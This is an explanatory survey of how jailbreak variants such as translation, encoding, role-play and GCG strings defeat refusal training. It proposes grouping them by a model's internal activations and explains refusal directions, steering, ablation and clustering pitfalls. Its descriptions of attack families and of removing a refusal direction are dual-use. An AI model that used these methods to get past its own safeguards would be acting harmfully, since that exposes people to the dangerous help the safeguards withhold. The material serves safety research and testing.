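# Grouping harmful-request variants by a language model's internal activations to test how safety training generalizes

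## How safety tests sort harmful requests, and the proposal to use activations instead

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants train them to decline requests that could do serious harm. Safety researchers test how far that training extends, because a model that declines a request in plain English may still answer it in another language or in disguise. Testers sort the many disguises into categories, which limit what they can learn from a test. In the main current schemes, people choose the categories by reading the prompts. The alternative is to record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing each disguised request, and group requests with similar activations.

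A person who wants help breaking into a stranger's bank account can ask a model in plain English. They can also translate the request into a language that is rare in the model's training text, write it in a code such as Base64 (a standard way of turning data into letters and digits), or set it in a short story whose hero robs the account. These last three versions have the same aim as the first and are called harmful-request variants. A variant crafted to get past a model's safeguards is usually called a "jailbreak". *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the model's output shifts away from refusal when the surface of the prompt changes but the intent stays the same.

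### What a held-out test measures

Models learn to refuse late in their training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast corpus, much of it from the internet and some of it toxic. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people. In preference training, people compare or score answers, and the model is trained, often by reinforcement learning, to be more likely to give the kind they prefer. Refusal training is the part of the last two stages that deals with harmful requests. It can cover only a small part of what the model learned in pretraining, so its value depends on whether the model generalizes it to cases that weren't in the training.

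Researchers use a held-out test to measure how far refusal training generalizes. They leave one group of variants out of the training, train on the rest, and measure the attack success rate on the missing group, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For example, they might train on plain and translated requests and test on encoded ones. The result suggests whether the model learned something about harmful aims (a low rate) or learned to spot particular forms (a high rate).

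Many tests are less demanding than this. In the consistency-training study, the researchers trained a model on 100 harmful requests with their jailbroken versions, then tested it on 100 other requests disguised in the same way. According to *CHASE* (2026), a study of adversarial training (training a model against attacks), earlier methods typically used one attack family for both training and testing.

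*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a wider test of a defence that rescales selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. The full version trains on three kinds of harmful example: plain requests, jailbreak templates written by people, and strings from an automatic search method called GCG. It rejects 96.58% of attacks on average, while a version trained only on plain requests rejects 96.44%. We can't tell from the family names whether the defence generalizes very well or whether the model processes the other two families much like plain requests, however odd they look. In the second case, the test would have been easier than it appeared.

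The choice of groups matters because scores differ widely between them. *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates models from the outside, found a 47-point gap between categories in its jailbreak tests, compared with 13.6 points in its tests of robustness to unfamiliar inputs in general. The paper compares current safety training to overfitting, where a system learns its training examples and little beyond them.

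### How people sort the variants now

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) contains one of the most detailed current schemes. MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs shared AI benchmarks. Its scheme divides single-prompt jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. The Perturbation family covers small changes of spelling or wording. Encoding Abuse covers changes in how the text represents its content, such as Unicode tricks. Overt Carriers are open attempts in ordinary language, such as role-play or an instruction to override the rules. Composition & Ordering covers prompts that depend on how their parts are combined or ordered. Each attack gets one label, for its dominant mechanism.

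The benchmark tests each harmful request both plainly and in disguise. The team put 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, to eight models with public weights. Disguising the requests raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rate varied widely with the type of disguise. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas (requests inside a structured container) 32.8%, while encoding, direct override and both kinds of perturbation drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. These figures are rough because the automatic judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and passed 16.4% of unsafe ones as safe, and its errors may vary with the type of attack.

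MLCommons keeps its attack set secret to stop developers from training on it. But it cannot know which variants each developer trained on, so this is not quite a held-out test.

The October benchmark uses the taxonomy from *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The taxonomy classifies attacks by how a prompt manipulates a model, but its rules for membership use only observable properties of the prompt. A "mechanism" here is therefore a way of constructing a prompt. The taxonomy doesn't specify what happens inside the model, which is sensible for a benchmark that has to work without access to any system's internals.

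Other schemes use different categories. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) use seven families to label 1,364 conversations, most of them in Italian, from an exercise in which 48 students attacked one model. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of the supervision systems that developers place around models, has three families. All of these schemes separate fiction from encoding, but they differ on translation. *BELLS-O* puts rare languages in one category with encoding. Giarrusso and colleagues also list them under encoding, but treat them separately from that parent category. The MLCommons taxonomy excludes multilingual attacks from its scope. None of these schemes was designed to establish whether models treat a translated request as a kind of encoded request, which is a factual question.

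*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023) had earlier tried to sort jailbreaks by cause, and proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be capable and obliging as well as safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For instance, an attacker might add a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin, because the model has learned to follow such instructions. The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may be able to read a form of request that it was never taught to refuse. On this account, the story about the bank robbery would mostly exploit competing objectives, and the encoded request would mostly exploit mismatched generalization.

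Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third cause, for regions where safety training has some examples but too few, and a fourth group of "mixed attacks" that draw on at least two causes. Newer schemes also keep the original division. Giarrusso and colleagues, for example, match competing objectives to their goal-conflict family and mismatched generalization to their encoding family. But the causes were hypotheses. People assigned attacks to them largely by reasoning from the prompt and the training process, and Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that why safeguards fail remains poorly understood.

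### Where named categories fall short

Real prompts rarely fit only one category. In the Italian data, most conversations needed several labels, and the counts for the seven families total 2,296 across 1,364 conversations. In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) sorted techniques by level of language, from spelling up to context. When they re-sorted the list from *Jailbroken*, they put poems and style injection in two classes each. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) arranges attacks in a grid of targets and techniques, and two of its cells require attacks that defeat two layers of defence together.

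MLCommons gives each attack only one label, which makes results easier to compare across years. But an attack can combine several techniques, and a request in code inside a role-play is still counted under only one of them. This causes leakage in held-out testing, because a researcher who removes the role-play category from training may leave in many role-play attacks that have other labels.

Category names also don't show how similar two kinds of request are to a model, and the choice of category can be arbitrary. For example, Maple and colleagues' February taxonomy lists leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, under Perturbation, separate from the encoding family, while Rao and colleagues put it in the same class as Base64. Both choices are reasonable readings of the text, but neither shows whether a model that has learned to refuse Base64 requests is close to refusing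 leetspeak ones.

Researchers can measure the distance between requests from the text itself by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes to summarize a passage. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used embeddings to check that its test prompts really differed from its training prompts. A classifier told the two apart with scores of 0.964 to 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and scored 0.503 on two halves of the training data. This shows that the prompts differ, but not that the difference matters to the model under test. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) studied prompt injection, a related attack in which planted text overrides an application's instructions. They point out that an ordinary embedding places texts by meaning, which may not match how someone built the attack. An embedding program instructed to represent construction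 did better, and its clusters' agreement with their taxonomy was about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

The hardest problem for named categories is that prompts that look alike may affect a model differently. The low success of encoded requests in the MLCommons results illustrates this. One model might decode the request, recognize the harm and refuse, while another might fail to decode it and reply with something harmless. Both responses count as safe in the encoding category, but the second is not evidence about refusal, and a more capable successor to that model may well decode the request and answer it. Maple and colleagues raise this possibility in the October paper. They also report that three large models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Their possible explanations include failure to understand the prompt, detection of the disguise, and mistakes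 by the judge. Their results do not distinguish among these explanations, which is often impossible to do from outputs alone.

### What a model computes on the way to an answer

A model first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes an update and adds it on. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector for token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and $u_{\ell,t}$ is the update from that layer, then

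$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + u_{\ell,t}.$$

The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Here it usually means the state of the residual stream. Many studies take it at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to write its response.

How prompts group depends on the layer where activations are measured. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plotted activations in a Llama 2 chat model for harmful requests, harmless requests and successful jailbreaks. The three kinds of prompt were mixed together at layer 5 but formed clearer clusters by layer 15.

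Since activations are vectors, researchers can subtract them. They average the activations for one set of prompts, say those the model refused, average those for another set, say those it answered, and take the difference:

$$d = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}.$$

The result is a direction, here a candidate refusal direction. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (5, 2) and (1, 2), the direction would be (4, 0), because the averages differ by 4 in the first number and match in the second. The direction reflects every average difference between the two sets, including accidental differences in length or topic, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

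Steering tests whether a direction does anything. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha d$, and watches for a change in behaviour. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), halfway to the average for refused prompts. Ablation removes the direction instead. With $\hat{d}$ as the direction scaled to length one,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d},$$

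so that (6, 3) becomes (0, 3). If the model stops refusing after ablation and refuses harmless requests after steering, the direction has a causal part in refusal. Neither result shows that it is the only such direction, and a large enough push in almost any direction can upset a model's output.

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the prompt or the response. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained lightweight classifiers on features from each layer, and these reliably distinguished jailbreaks from benign prompts, even at early layers. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

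These tools can already show that a distinction people draw matters little inside a model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on five categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and financial harm. For each category, the researchers estimated a direction in the model's activations from 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals, then used it to defend the model on the other four. The attack success rate on those four stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the rate with their general-purpose direction, so the choice of category made little difference to this defence. The study compared only categories of harm, so it leaves open whether request variants such as translation, encoding and fiction would also merge.

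### The proposal

Activations can be used to sort a whole collection of prompts as well as to compare two sets. A researcher runs a model on many harmful requests, each in its plain form and in many variants, and records the activations. For each variant, the researcher can subtract the activation of the plain request to get a difference vector, which roughly represents what the disguise changed. Variants with similar vectors go into one group, even if their text looks different. If the groups meet the criteria for a useful shift axis, they can serve as one, meaning a way in which test prompts differ from safety-training prompts. The researcher then leaves whole groups out of safety training and tests whether the model refuses the requests in them.

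It is not yet known whether such groups would make better test categories than named ones. They would be more useful if variants in the same group tended to fail together, so that a result on one predicted results on the others, and if the distance between groups indicated how hard it is to generalize from training to test. But the groups might only reproduce the named categories with more work, or reflect features unrelated to safety, such as prompt length. *TERM* (2026) provides a first hint that activations do not sort jailbreaks neatly. It plots the updates from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and jailbreak families are scattered over several regions and overlap with benign prompts. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts the larger distances, and the paper treats it as qualitative evidence only.

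The other open question is whether activation-based groups are stable. A named category means the same thing for every model, and an outside auditor can check it by reading the prompt. An activation-based grouping initially describes one model at one layer after one stage of training, and only people with access to the model's internals can compute it. Damianakis and Psounis chose to embed the text of attacks instead of using any model's activations, partly because they argue that individual models' weaknesses are idiosyncratic and depend more on model family and training than on capability. If they are right, a grouping from one model may not apply well to another. That could be acceptable, or even an advantage, for a developer who wants to test a single model. A shared benchmark would need groups that reappear across models and layers and persist through the safety training whose effects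 they are supposed to measure.

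## Building a grouping from activations and judging it

Researchers build an activation-based grouping in several steps, from writing the prompts to clustering the activations, and their choices at each step can change the groups. Standard scores measure how compact the groups are and how closely they match named categories, but only further experiments can show whether the groups would make good test categories.

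### Collecting the activations

The researcher starts by writing the same harmful requests in every form being studied. If the role-play prompts were mostly about fraud and the translated ones mostly about weapons, their activations would differ by topic as well as by disguise. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) used 352 harmful requests and 25 types of jailbreak in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They left the types that rarely worked out of their main analysis because they wanted activation directions that could turn successful attacks into refusals. A grouping meant to predict failures of safety training needs those weak variants too, so that the researcher can see what separates them from the strong ones.

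Many disguises have more than one part. An encoded prompt, for example, usually places the altered text inside a template that tells the model an encoding is in use. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two parts by also testing the template around unaltered text. They measured the harm gap, a model's refusal rate for harmful requests minus its rate for harmless ones on similar themes. The full disguise, with letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets, shrank this gap. The template was responsible on two of the four models and the letters on a third. A difference vector labelled "encoding" could likewise mostly reflect the template.

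The wording of a template also affects the direction computed from it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model senses that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical tasks in 36 combinations of framings and computed a direction from each. Directions from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different framings. One task was enough to recover a framing's direction almost exactly, so more tasks would not have helped. By the same logic, a study with one role-play template and hundreds of requests would measure that template very precisely but reveal little about role-play in general. It would need several templates for each type of variant.

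The next choice is where in the model to take activations. Ball and colleagues used the last token of the instruction and a middle layer (the 16th in models with 7 billion parameters), reasoning that middle layers carry high-level meaning. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared directions for different kinds of refusal and used separate validation prompts to pick each model's layer and token. In Llama 3 8B, they added directions at one layer and took the directions they removed from another, so the best layer can depend on how the directions are used.

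Smaller decisions also matter. Noël ran 12 versions of one procedure that all fit its published description but differed in details such as which layers to include and how to treat line endings. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other factor. The safest approach is to settle them before looking at any groups.

With the layer and token fixed, let $h_{i,v}$ be the activation for request $i$ in variant $v$, and $h_{i,0}$ the activation for the same request in plain form. The difference vector, and its average over $n$ requests, are

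$$\delta_{i,v} = h_{i,v} - h_{i,0}, \qquad \bar{\delta}_v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{i,v}.$$

The subtraction removes much of what the request itself contributes, such as its topic. A researcher can cluster either the separate vectors or the average for each variant type. Averages are less noisy, but using them means assuming that all prompts of a given type belong together. If role-play prompts fell into two distinct groups, their average would lie between the two and hide the split.

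### Turning vectors into groups

Most of these studies compare vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

A clustering algorithm needs a distance, usually $1-\cos(x,y)$. This distance is zero between two disguises that shift the activation in the same direction, even if one shifts it much further. That may be a mistake if the size of the shift affects whether the attack works.

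Cosine similarity can also be high simply because a model's activations tend to lie together far from zero, so any two point in roughly the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2, using an average vector for each token in the vocabulary. At the last layer, the typical distance from these vectors to their common centre was only 0.3 times the centre's distance from zero. The usual remedy is to subtract the overall average before comparing. Difference vectors already cancel any offset that plain and disguised requests share, but they may still share a component of their own, since most disguises add text.

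A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the comparison too, as *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found in speech models. A stronger correction, called whitening, rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening brought the average similarity of randomly chosen vectors to between 0.001 and 0.040 in all seven models. However, whitening also makes directions that contain mostly noise count as much as informative ones.

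Joad and colleagues grouped 11 refusal directions with a common clustering method that starts with every vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They measured closeness in two ways. Average linkage uses the mean distance between the members of two groups, and complete linkage uses the largest. Both measures produced the same two groups, but they placed one ambiguous direction differently when the directions were divided into three or more. In k-means, another common method, the researcher chooses the number of groups and the algorithm places each group's centre as close as possible to its members.

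The silhouette score helps to choose the number of groups. For a vector $x$, let $a(x)$ be its average distance to the other members of its group, and $b(x)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x)-a(x)}{\max\{a(x),\,b(x)\}},$$

and the score for the grouping is the average of $s(x)$ over all vectors. It runs from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means compact, well-separated groups, and one near 0 means groups that barely separate. A vector alone in its group gets 0 by convention. Joad and colleagues settled on two groups because that division had the best score.

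A low silhouette score can still reflect real structure. *FailureScope* (2026) groups benchmark questions largely by models' results on them, and its main grouping scored only 0.119. In a rerun that scored 0.140, the researchers shuffled the results and clustered them again 1,000 times. The shuffled data averaged −0.085 and never reached the real score. This comparison is more informative than a fixed cut-off, but it only rules out chance, so the groups could still follow prompt length.

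The number of groups shouldn't be chosen using the outcome they are supposed to predict, because that makes the groups look more predictive than they would be on new data. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (2026) clustered activations from true and invented answers, and chose the number of clusters that brought each cluster's rate of invented answers closest to 0% or 100%. The same mistake here would be choosing the number of groups that best separated successful attacks from failed ones.

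Finally, the researcher needs a rule for new prompts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a new activation $h$ with the centres of two groups, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$s(h) = \cos(h,\mu_1) - \cos(h,\mu_2).$$

A positive result puts the prompt in the first group and a negative one in the second. With more than two groups, the prompt goes to the group whose centre is most similar to it. Zhao and colleagues caution that zero may not be the best threshold when groups overlap. A threshold that works on one dataset may also fail on another, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports for detecting harmful requests.

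Difference vectors are also harder to compute for real users' prompts, which don't come with a plain version to subtract. Someone must write one, or the grouping must use the original activations, which contain much more information about the topic.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, and a researcher averaged the difference vectors for four variants. In the first, the model must play a persona. In the second, the prompt imposes style rules on the answer. The other two are translations, one into a widely used language and one into a rarely used language. The invented vectors are (4, 1) for persona, (4, 2) for style rules, (1, 4) for the widely used language and (4, 3) for the rarely used one. Their cosine similarities are:

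| | Persona | Style rules | Widely used language | Rarely used language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Style rules | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Widely used language | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Rarely used language | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

If the researcher asks for two groups, average linkage first joins style rules with the rarely used language, then adds persona, which leaves the widely used language in a group by itself. A person would probably have labelled persona and style rules "framing" and the two languages "language".

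The adjusted Rand index measures how far two groupings agree, beyond what chance would produce. It counts pairs of items that both groupings put together. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of items in both activation-based group $i$ and named category $j$, let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the sizes of those groups, and let $n$ be the number of items. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\sum_{ij}\binom{n_{ij}}{2} - E}{\frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}+\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}\right] - E}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_i\binom{a_i}{2}\,\sum_j\binom{b_j}{2}}{\binom{n}{2}}.$$

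Here $\binom{m}{2}$ is the number of pairs among $m$ items, and $E$ is the number of shared pairs expected by chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

The example has six possible pairs. The activation-based grouping puts three of them together and the labels put two together, so chance alone would give $3 \times 2 / 6 = 1$ shared pair. The two groupings share exactly one pair, persona with style rules, so the index is 0.

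Now suppose the researcher uses only the second coordinate, with values of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The cosine similarity between any two positive numbers is 1, so the researcher uses k-means with ordinary distance instead. The tightest division into two groups puts 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. This matches the labels exactly, so the index is 1.

The model is the same in both cases, so the choice of coordinates determines the grouping. The first coordinate might track prompt length, since personas and style rules add text and models often split rare languages into more tokens, in which case the first grouping put the long prompts together. The second result isn't strong evidence for the labels either, because a real model has thousands of coordinates, and a researcher who searched them could probably find one that reproduced almost any division of four variants.

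The activation-based grouping, which ignores the labels, has a silhouette score of 0.66 with cosine distance, compared with 0.37 for the named grouping. Its clusters are therefore more clearly separated, but the score alone isn't enough to decide which grouping is better.

Real comparisons can give an index near zero as well. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for narrow kinds of harm, clustered the probes' weights at each of 32 layers, and compared the clusters with broader harm categories. The index averaged 0.0003 and never rose above 0.072. The model may organize harms differently from how people do, or the probe weights may have been too noisy to cluster. Either could produce a low index, so a low value needs a check that the clusters would reappear in new data.

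The index also needs one label for each variant, which the MLCommons taxonomy supplies. It cannot measure whether a category's variants group together from a single example. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues includes at least one attack from each of its eight categories but does not cover all seventeen mechanisms, so a comparison may require extra variants.

### Five criteria for a useful shift axis

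Agreement with named categories isn't the goal. To be useful as a shift axis, a grouping should meet five criteria:

1. Variants in the same group have similar failure rates.
2. Safety training on one variant carries over more to others in its group than to variants in other groups.
3. The further a test variant is from the training variants, the more refusal drops.
4. A tester can assign a new prompt to a group before knowing how the model responds to it.
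5. The groups stay much the same when the researcher changes details that shouldn't matter.

The first criterion is the easiest to check, but two variants can have the same failure rate for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful requests written in lookalike letters. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also refused 99% of harmless requests in the same form, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 30%. Testing only harmful requests would have hidden this difference. Including harmless requests in every variant helps show whether a model refuses because of a request's harmful content or its format.

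The second criterion is closest to the purpose of a held-out test. Let $A_j$ be the attack success rate on variant $j$ before training, and $A_{j\mid i}$ the rate after training the model to refuse variant $i$. The carry-over is

$$c_{i \to j} = A_j - A_{j\mid i}.$$

Suppose safety training on personas cut the success rate of attacks using style rules from 60% to 20%, and of attacks using a rarely used language from 60% to 50%. The carry-over would be 40 points in the first case and 10 in the second, which would support grouping personas with style rules. Starting rates matter because a success rate of 10% can't fall by 40 points. Checking every pair among 25 variants would take 25 training runs, each tested on all 25. Researchers may be tempted to skip this work and rely on the first criterion alone.

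The third criterion is that the distance between groups predicts how much carry-over drops from one to the other. Groups could meet the second criterion even if these distances were meaningless, as long as carry-over was higher within groups than between them. If distance predicted the drop, a developer could estimate how demanding a test was before running it. The researcher should measure the distances before the safety training, since the training may change the activations.

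The fourth criterion rules out groups defined by results, such as "attacks that worked". Such groups can't help design a new test, though they can summarize a finished one.

For the fifth, a researcher can redraw the requests, swap templates, or change the distance or linkage rule, then recompute the groups and compare them by the adjusted Rand index. In a similar test, Joad and colleagues recomputed a general refusal direction 100 times from random sets of 32 refused and 32 answered prompts, and the results had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the direction from the full data. Noël's results suggest that new templates are a harder test than redrawn requests. Checking stability across models also requires measures that work when the models' coordinates don't correspond.

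*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) proposes a related ranking of evidence for claims about what a model represents. The weakest is a probe that separates two categories, because models distinguish any two categories that differ in meaning. A probe that works on a category left out of its training is stronger, and a direction whose removal changes behaviour is stronger still. Most published clusters of jailbreak activations provide the weakest kind. Ball and colleagues found that their own clusters resembled a sorting by meaning. They warn that clustering together need not indicate a shared process, and that dissimilar jailbreaks may work in similar ways.

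### When the distances reflect something else

Prompt length may affect the grouping, since a role-play prompt may add several hundred tokens to a request while a spelling change adds almost none. One check is to group the variants by token count alone and compare the result with the activation-based grouping. Another is to add harmless text to the short variants until all have similar lengths, then group them again. If the groups change, length probably helped define them.

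Topic is easy to control when every variant uses the same requests. Joad and colleagues couldn't do this because their refusal categories involve different requests, such as a question about the model's personal life or a request for help with a crime. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt without showing it the refusal category, then grouped the labels into 18 topics. Every category covered many topics, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories. Topic alone therefore could not explain the geometry, though unequal mixtures of topics might still have influenced it.

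Whether activations group by language or by request can depend on the layer. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in several languages and calculated two silhouette scores at every layer, one for grouping by language and one for grouping by request. In Llama 3.1 8B, language scores were high in the early and late layers and low in the middle, while request scores showed the opposite pattern. Results were similar in four Qwen models. A researcher who used last-layer activations might therefore conclude that translations form their own group, while one who used a middle layer might find that translated requests stay close to their originals.

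Activations may also reflect the surface wording that named categories already capture. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on last-layer activations to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases came close. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts malicious. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to break the sentence patterns, the activation classifiers correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them harmless.

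*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports more mixed results. Its probes clearly beat a word-based method on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but they lost much of this advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Activations seem to contain some information beyond the words, but researchers need to compare an activation-based grouping with one made from the text alone before attributing its success to the model's internals.

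### Why plots can mislead

Many papers show clusters in a two-dimensional plot. One common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps the first two or three. The distinction that matters for safety may lie in a direction that PCA discards. In the worked example, the first PCA direction accounts for 89% of the variation and separates the variant in the widely used language from the other three. The "framing" and "language" labels would be hard to guess from that plot.

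PCA also computes its directions from all the points in the plot, so adding or removing some can move the rest. *TERM* shows seven jailbreak families in three-dimensional PCA plots with four different sets of harmless prompts. According to the paper, the plots alone do not establish whether a shared safety direction exists in the original space.

t-SNE, the other common method, can distort distances severely, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025). The method's output doesn't change if the same constant is added to every squared distance in the data. With a large enough constant, all the points become almost equally far apart, and the clusters nearly vanish from the data but remain in the plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data whose own score is as close to 0 as one likes. The opposite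 error is possible too: in one demonstration, a single added point destroyed the picture of two real clusters.

Sample size can change a t-SNE plot. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) plotted activations from one layer of Vicuna 7B. With 60 examples of each type, jailbreaks lay between harmful and harmless prompts, as an earlier study had found. With 500 of each, they clustered on the harmful side. Plots are useful for spotting errors and suggesting ideas, but silhouette scores and group assignments should be computed from the original vectors.

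### The problem of circularity

A grouping can also be useless even if it predicts failures perfectly. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a point where whether the model will refuse or answer is already determined. The activations may form two groups, one with many successful attacks and one with few, but these groups only reflect what the model is about to do.

Many studies take activations from the last token of a prompt, which is risky. In chat models, that token usually belongs to the fixed template that follows the user's message. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there cluster by refusal, while those at the end of the user's own text cluster more by harmfulness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) likewise places the refusal decision at a template token just before the answer, where the prompt's moral content could not be read, although it could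 be read at earlier tokens.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example, although it concerns questions a model can't answer rather than harmful requests. A probe at layer 28 of Qwen3 1.7B separated refusals from wrong answers. When the researchers translated the probe's direction into tokens, the top ten were all versions of "as". Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe had detected the opening the model was about to write.

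The fourth criterion gives only partial protection. A tester can meet it by assigning a prompt to a group from the activations at its last token, before any answer appears, even though those activations in effect already determine whether the model will refuse. Using activations from earlier tokens and layers reduces this risk. It also helps to check whether the grouping predicts failures better than the refusal direction alone, on prompts that were not used to build either.

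A grouping that only restates the model's decisions is poorly suited to predicting how safety training on one variant carries over to others. Suppose three variants all get past a model's safeguards. Such a grouping will put all three together, so it can't show whether training the model to refuse the first will also stop the second but not the third.

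## Comparing attack types by their activation vectors

Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks by how they change a model's activations. Their 2024 preprint covers 25 types of jailbreak and four chat models with public weights: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. The version they published in March 2026 adds one type and three Llama models. Their results and later ones suggest that successful attacks share one large effect, which is to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. It is less clear whether the attacks also differ in ways that matter for safety training.

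For each attack type, the researchers took the difference vectors for 282 harmful requests at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer, and averaged them into one jailbreak vector.

### How similar the vectors are

In the preprint's PCA plots, the difference vectors cluster by attack type. Related types also appear close together in the two Vicuna models, with separate regions for personas, fictional settings and style manipulation. This pattern is less clear in Qwen and MPT.

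The clustering by type isn't surprising, because most types are fixed templates, so two prompts of the same type share nearly all of their added text. The clustering of related types is more informative because their templates use different words, although the templates may still be similar in length or format. The main text of the published version omits these plots and relies on two other results.

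The vectors for different attack types point in broadly similar directions. In the preprint, most pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. In the published version, the averages for the four original models range from 0.49 to 0.66 and are highest in the two larger models. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.5 have a substantial component in common but still differ more than they agree, because each has a component along the other that is half its length and a component at right angles that is 0.87 of its length.

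Ball and colleagues added two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating the requests into Italian, to check that the similarity wasn't just a general feature of the models' activations. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, which makes the similarity among jailbreaks more meaningful. The Italian result is hard to interpret, though, because Italian rarely worked as an attack on these models and translation doesn't wrap the request in a template, as many of the other disguises do. Its low similarity could come from the change of language, the attack's low success rate or the lack of added text. A role-play template that usually fails would have been a useful third control.

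### Stopping one attack with another's vector

The researchers also used the vectors to steer the models. They took 20 successful examples of each attack type and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's activations at every token. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and included a random vector for comparison. On the four original models, no more than 14% of the attacks still succeeded on average after subtracting any of the jailbreak vectors, and for most vectors the figure was below 5%. With random vectors, 57% to 71% still succeeded.

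The vector for GCG, the automatic search method, stopped every sampled attack on the three models where the researchers used it. Shared wording is unlikely to explain this, because GCG adds strings that look like gibberish and its prompts have little wording in common with a persona or a poem.

When Ball and colleagues instead added the vectors, the models gave harmful answers much more often than with a random vector. The vectors therefore contain at least part of what makes the attacks succeed.

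Some of the steering effect may come from disrupting the model in general. Random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks, sometimes because the noise produced answers that no longer addressed the question. Qwen refused almost everything after steering, but it also lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The Vicuna and MPT models lost at most 2.8 points.

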